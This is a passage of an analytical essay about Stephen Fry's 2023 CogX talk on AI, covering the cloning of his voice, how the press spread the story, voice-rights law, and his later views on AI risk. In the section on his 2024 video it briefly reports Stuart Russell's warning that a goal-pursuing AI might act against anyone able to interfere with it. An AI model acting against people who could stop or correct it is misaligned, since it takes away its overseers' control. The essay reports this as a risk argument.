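Fry had expected trouble with regulation for two other reasons. The first was that American rules "won't work abroad". This is true of open-weight models, since an evaluator in California cannot restrain a model that someone has downloaded from a Chinese developer. The second was a lack of trust. The BBC and the rules of the road date from a time when people obeyed an established class of officials. Fry was glad that time had gone, but he thought that as a result people now trusted neither governments nor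 Silicon Valley. He could name only David Attenborough as someone whose word everyone would accept. He offered no solution to this lack of trust, which may be a bigger obstacle than any technical one.

### The tsunami, jobs and Fry's hopes

Fry explained that the family on the beach was the human race. The currents out at sea were robotics, quantum computing, gene editing, new materials and devices that connect brains to computers. Any of them could transform human life, and AI would amplify them all until they met and came ashore as a tsunami. This image fits poorly with his comparison to the motor car, because people can regulate traffic but can only run from a tsunami. Fry seems to have noticed the problem, since he spoke of waves "governed and ungovernable". By the following year he preferred to call AI a "creeping tide", as Roar News reported.

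Fry said little about jobs. He mentioned the actors' strike, noted that chatbots could save labour for paralegals and report writers, and included "unemployment" in a list of bad outcomes. He said that governments were planning for a way of life and work "that will very shortly no longer exist". He had discussed jobs at more length at Hay. CogX also had a separate panel on AI and work, which an attendee described on a blog at City, University of London (2024).

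More than three years later, that world of work still exists, although it may be getting harder to enter. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The researchers found that the shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could explain some of it. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that summer, only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited it with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The survey is compatible with the estimated shortfall because people who never got a first job would not report losing one.

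Fry balanced his warnings with hopes that AI would bring new medicines, better ways to teach children and rehabilitate criminals, solutions to logistical problems, and an understanding of how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of most known proteins before he spoke, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Fry also suggested that AI might offer "the best chance for a solution to itself", and perhaps to climate change. Software that recognises cloned voices better than people do is a modest example of AI countering its own dangers. These hopes took up only a few sentences, but they are part of why the talk was not simply a call to stop AI development.

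### Prometheus, Zeus and the singularity

Fry ended with the singularity, which he defined as the moment when AI reaches human-like self-consciousness. The word usually means the point at which "technology runs irreversibly away from us", as the programme for London's Battle of Ideas festival described it six weeks later. An AI could improve itself beyond anyone's control without being conscious, and a conscious AI might be no more intelligent than a dog. METR's evidence of faster progress is therefore relevant to the usual meaning but not to Fry's.

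Fry asked whether people should make a conscious machine if they could. In the Greek myth, as he told it, Zeus tolerated humans as long as they had no fire. The Titan Prometheus, who loved humans, stole fire from Olympus and gave it to them. For Fry, fire meant both the flame that melts metal and the "divine fire" of self-awareness and creativity. Zeus was terrified that humans would unseat the gods, so he chained Prometheus to a mountainside, where an eagle tore out his liver every day. Fry said people were now in the position of the gods, with some terrified that others would give the divine spark to their machines, the "clever little parrots".

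In Hesiod's version, Zeus sends Pandora to punish humanity for accepting the fire Prometheus stole, so the myth at the end of the talk continues the one near the beginning. Fry did not make that connection on stage.

Fry told the audience that they had to decide whether to be Prometheus or Zeus, but that there was "no right answer". All anyone could agree on, he said, was that it was "a fucking weird time to be alive". The reporter for TechInformed wondered whether the choice had to be so binary, and whether Prometheus could have worked with Zeus. A more basic problem is that Prometheus knew what he was stealing, whereas people might create a conscious machine without deciding to, because nobody knows what would make a machine conscious or how to tell if one already was. Fry also left out what people would owe such a machine.

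## Reaction to the talk and what followed

Newspapers around the world quoted Fry's closing line about a "weird time to be alive", but usually out of sequence. Taylor's Fortune report, published the next morning, joined it to Fry's remark that technology is a verb, so that it reads as a comment on how fast technology moves. Fry had made that remark well before he discussed values or China, and he delivered the closing line after telling the story of Prometheus and Zeus.

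### From Fortune to the Spanish press

Taylor also shortened Fry's prediction that AI models "that can improve themselves" would advance faster than any earlier technology. Taylor omitted the quoted words, so the prediction covers every AI model. Taylor did not mention that Fry had first heard about the clip "six months or so" earlier, so a reader could easily think he had only just found it.

These small differences show which outlets relied on which. Murray's *Stephen Fry says his agents ‘went ballistic’ over AI impersonation* (2023), in the Independent, credited Fortune and printed the same joined quotation, with the same words missing. Business Insider's *'Harry Potter' audiobook narrator Stephen Fry said AI was used to steal his voice* (2023) cited Fortune and the film-industry site Deadline. Harrison Dupré's *Yer an AI, Harry*, in Futurism, relied on Deadline.

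Even TechInformed, which covered the festival itself, has the joined quotation, and one of its sentences is almost identical to one in Business Insider. Its report that a documentary used the cloned voice is therefore weaker evidence, because the reporter may have taken the claim from other news stories. But TechInformed did report Fry's argument about rival states and his ending on Prometheus and Zeus, both of which Taylor, Murray and Business Insider left out. Fortune had framed the talk as a story about the actors' strike, with quotations from Brian Cox and Simon Pegg, and an argument about Chinese values did not obviously fit that story.

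The OECD's *Stephen Fry's Voice Illegally Cloned by AI Using Harry Potter Audiobooks*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, is the best record of the story's spread. It lists 46 articles dated from 16 to 22 September. Variety's article and 20 others came out on 19 September, and the Guardian's came out the next day. Nearly half of the 46 were in Spanish, from outlets including El Mundo in Spain and Infobae in Argentina.

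Fry fell from the stage after finishing the talk and broke his leg, pelvis and several ribs, which helped to keep the story in the news. By 21 September, the Mirror and the Argentine newspaper Los Andes were mentioning both the cloned voice and his hospitalisation in their headlines.

About half of the headlines on the list described the cloning as theft. Fry had complained that it happened without his knowledge or permission, but he did not call it theft or illegal. Business Insider wrote that someone had used the technology "to create audio illegally" and attributed this to reports including Fortune's, although Taylor had not written that. Business Insider also said the audio came from a "mashup", which Fry had denied.

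### The OECD's automated entry

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the database to track harm from AI. Software sorts the news reports and writes the explanations, which the OECD says are not its official views. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system has caused harm, which can include a breach of legal rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

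The software classed 45 of the 46 reports as incidents, usually on the grounds that the clone had violated Fry's intellectual property and personal rights. It classed the New York Post's report as a hazard, and the stated reason was that the article described no injury or legal violation that had already happened. Business Insider published an article with a nearly identical headline on the same day, so the software seems to have given different labels to much the same story.

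The OECD entry's label "incident" is defensible, since Fry said someone had already cloned his voice without asking. But the word "illegally" in the entry's title isn't evidence that anyone broke the law. The software-generated explanations cite no statute or court decision, and some add claims that nobody has established. The explanation for one Spanish report, for example, includes a claim that someone was commercially exploiting the voice. The length of the list of articles is not much evidence either, because so many of them repeat a few early reports.

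### Online discussion

Little of the online discussion survives. Most of what remains is on Lemmy, a small network of forums similar to Reddit, and cannot be used to judge public opinion. A thread in Lemmy's Technology community began on 18 September with a link to Taylor's article, so the participants were arguing about Fortune's version of the talk. They discussed voices, scams and actors' pay, and said little about the rest of Fry's talk.

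The main worry was fraud. One participant under Taylor's headline imagined a grandmother getting a call in a perfect copy of her frightened grandchild's voice, made from public Facebook videos. Another, who had tried cloning software, replied that a decent copy took hours of audio and that no call centre would go to the trouble. This person also claimed to have tested VALL-E and found it useless, but others pointed out that Microsoft had never released VALL-E, so the test must have used someone else's imitation. The sceptic was wrong about the effort, as the $150 fake of President Biden's voice showed four months later.

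Another commenter objected that people had always done impressions of each other and that this was not really AI. In one saved copy of Taylor's thread, that comment had a score of −13, while a reply that human mimics could never match the scale of computers had 39.

Participants agreed less about Fry himself. One had no sympathy for rich actors and looked forward to artificial stars. Others answered that the money would go to a smaller and richer group of owners, and one asked how much an actor had to earn before people stopped caring about his career. Some wanted regulation, while others thought it was too late for that and suggested that families agree on passwords.

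Two people also recommended a YouTube channel on which a fake David Attenborough explains the lore of the game Warhammer 40,000. Fry thought Attenborough was the one person everyone still trusted. One of the two enjoyed the channel but was sure Attenborough had not agreed to it.

In another thread, *Striking actor Stephen Fry says his voice was stolen*, a commenter recalled that AT&T had paid actors in the 1990s and 2000s to record sounds for its synthetic voices. The actors received no royalties, but unlike Fry they knew what the recordings were for.

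### What protected Fry's voice in 2023

Whether cloning Fry's voice broke the law depends on who did it, where and for what purpose, none of which Fry has ever said publicly. English law gave him no general right to control his own voice, so he would have had to rely on laws meant for other things.

| Law | How it could help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The owner of the audiobooks can object if someone copies them to train software | Fry may not be the owner, and new speech in his voice does not copy a recording |
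| Performers' rights | A performer can object if someone copies a recorded performance | Fry may have signed these rights over, and they do not cover imitation |
| Passing off | A celebrity can sue over a false endorsement | He must show that it misled people and damaged his goodwill |
| Data protection | A recording of an identifiable person is usually personal data | There are exemptions for journalism and art, and he must find out who holds the data |

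Passing off was probably the most promising legal claim against the product endorsement Fry feared. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won a passing-off case against the radio station Talksport, which had doctored a photograph of him holding a phone so that he appeared to be holding a radio. A faked voice-over for a brand would be a similar deception.

During the strike, the law firm Taylor Wessing published a comment advising Fry not to panic. That was reasonable advice for Fry, who had agents, money and a name that companies would pay to use. It would be less reassuring to an unknown narrator, because the law of passing off protects the commercial value of a reputation rather than the voice itself.

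### The strike settlement

The actors' union settled with the studios eight weeks after Fry's talk, and members ratified the contract in December 2023 with 78% in favour. There is no evidence that the talk influenced the terms, and the union had published its demands on AI before Fry spoke.

Under the contract, a studio that scans an actor to make a digital replica must get the actor's consent and give a "reasonably specific" description of how it will use the replica. If the replica appears in scenes the actor would otherwise have performed, the studio must pay the actor for the days they would have worked. This removed much of the financial incentive to scan someone once and never hire them again.

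A studio can also build a replica from old recordings, without the actor taking part. It still needs consent, but the contract sets no minimum fee, so the actor has to negotiate one. The contract makes exceptions for uses that the US Constitution protects as free speech, such as satire and some historical works. It did not ban studios from training AI on performances, which had been one of the union's complaints, and it bound only the companies that signed it.

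### The law since the talk

State law provides the main protection for a voice in the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Bette Midler could sue Ford under California law for hiring a singer to imitate her in an advertisement. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extends protection to simulated voices and allows claims against companies whose software exists mainly to make unauthorised copies. Since January 2025, California law has barred enforcement of certain vague contract terms that let an employer replace a performer with a digital replica, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer.

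The case closest to Fry's is *Lehrman v. Lovo*. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, said they had sold recordings to anonymous clients, which they believed were for research or tests, and that the company Lovo then sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let them pursue claims under the state's privacy and consumer protection laws. He dismissed their claim that the clones infringed copyright, because American copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from imitating the sounds in it. Fry would face the same difficulty if he argued that the Dutch narration copied his Harry Potter readings.

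In 2025, Congress passed the narrower TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. The NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, proposed a national right to control digital replicas of one's voice and likeness, which is much closer to what Fry would have needed.

Britain has moved more slowly. In a consultation that closed in February 2025, the government asked whether the country needed a new personality right, but Parliament has not created one. Parliament has made it an offence to create intimate deepfake images of adults without their consent. That offence would not cover Fry's example of a cloned voice reading pornography if there were no picture.

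British copyright law also has a gap for AI models trained abroad. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's pictures. By the same reasoning, an audiobook publisher would struggle to stop a voice model trained overseas from being sold in Britain.

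### The "70% risk" video

In the summer of 2024 Fry narrated an online video about a "$100 billion plan with a 70 percent risk of killing us all". Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a “70% Risk of Killing Us All”* (2024) made the 70 percent figure sound like Fry's own and did not give its origin.

The 70% figure almost certainly came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He had told the New York Times that June that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The video's wording goes further than his estimate, which included catastrophes that would not kill everyone. He was also much more pessimistic than most of the field. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their median estimate for human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5%.

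The video made a better case about control than the end of the CogX talk, which had focused on conscious machines. In the video, Stuart Russell says people should worry about machines "not because they're conscious, but because they're competent". A system pursuing a goal might act against anyone who could interfere with it. Fry also relayed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that stopping AI could be a mistake if the technology would have saved humanity from another disaster.

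### From Silicon Valley's promises to a call for prohibition

Fry's next big lecture, at King's College London on 12 September 2024, was much harsher about technology companies. He called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg "the worst polluters in human history", according to Roar News, though at CogX he had thought it "must mean something" that they supported regulation. He described himself as "the chump who thought social media could save the world", according to the university's *AI development should not be left to tech companies* (2024).

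Fry now divided the danger among countries, corporations and criminals, the "three Cs", which he said were united by greed. This was an improvement on his CogX argument, which had mainly blamed China and Russia, because it also covered the companies building the most powerful systems and the fraudsters using them.

Fry also changed his comparison for regulating AI. TidBITS's *AI: A Means to an End or a Means to Our End?* noted that he had adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of regulating it like money instead of like cars or nuclear weapons. Money crosses borders, and governments cooperate to police it, so the comparison addresses Fry's earlier worry that American rules would not work abroad. The precedent is not reassuring, though, because money laundering persists despite that cooperation, and TidBITS brought up the difficulty of controlling cryptocurrency.

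Fry ended by quoting Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons, which asked people to remember their humanity. A participant in the TidBITS discussion pointed out that companies do not own nuclear weapons but are the main developers of AI. Fry's practical answer was for universities, unions, courts and ordinary people to put pressure on political leaders.

In January 2025 he spoke at Bett, an education technology show in London. The Independent's *Sir Stephen Fry says AI is ‘not immune from contamination’* (2025) reported that he compared AI to a water supply that could fill with "raw sewage and chemicals", which repeated his "slime" argument from CogX. He also said AI could be valuable in schools, where it could teach children by questioning them. He wanted AI to "declare itself" and never pretend to be real. His CogX clip had worked because it was not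 identified as AI. A rule requiring identification would help with honest companies, but fraudsters who clone voices would have every reason to ignore it.

That spring, visitors to the Hay Festival could hear an AI double of Fry's voice in an installation called *Vocalize*. Two of its directors, Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund, had previously made a deepfake of President Nixon announcing the deaths of the Apollo 11 astronauts. Hay Festival's *Sage & Jester*, a page named after the production company, billed *Vocalize* as an installation "with Sir Stephen Fry", which strongly suggests that he agreed to take part. The page does not give the terms, such as which words the double could speak or what would happen to it afterwards, and consent to one installation does not imply consent to later uses.

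At CogX Fry had declined to choose between Prometheus, who gave humans fire, and Zeus, who wanted to withhold it. In October 2025 he sided with Zeus on superintelligence by signing a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Fry argued that people could enjoy the benefits of AI without superintelligence.

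### The 2026 interviews

By 2026 interviewers were asking Fry more about art and the nature of intelligence. In *Interview with Sir Stephen Fry on AI and the future of Creativity* (2026), the art movement Intentism asked him about companies taking writers' and musicians' work without permission, and about machines that seem intelligent but have no intentions.

He discussed similar questions with Marcus Weldon, who had also joined him on stage at King's. According to Newsweek's *AI Impact*, a newsletter from around March, Fry thought language models resembled people because both can combine a lot of information into a coherent answer. He thought they were useful for sketching characters and plots, but doubted that they could make truly human art, because art grows out of experience that begins in infancy. He also recalled an archbishop of Canterbury defining wisdom as "the ability to cope",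 which machines do not have to do.

Fry's demonstration complicates this view, because reading aloud is a performance and he had praised the clone's intonation at CogX. He could reply that the clone's skill came from a man who did have a childhood, but a listener who enjoyed the narration might not care.
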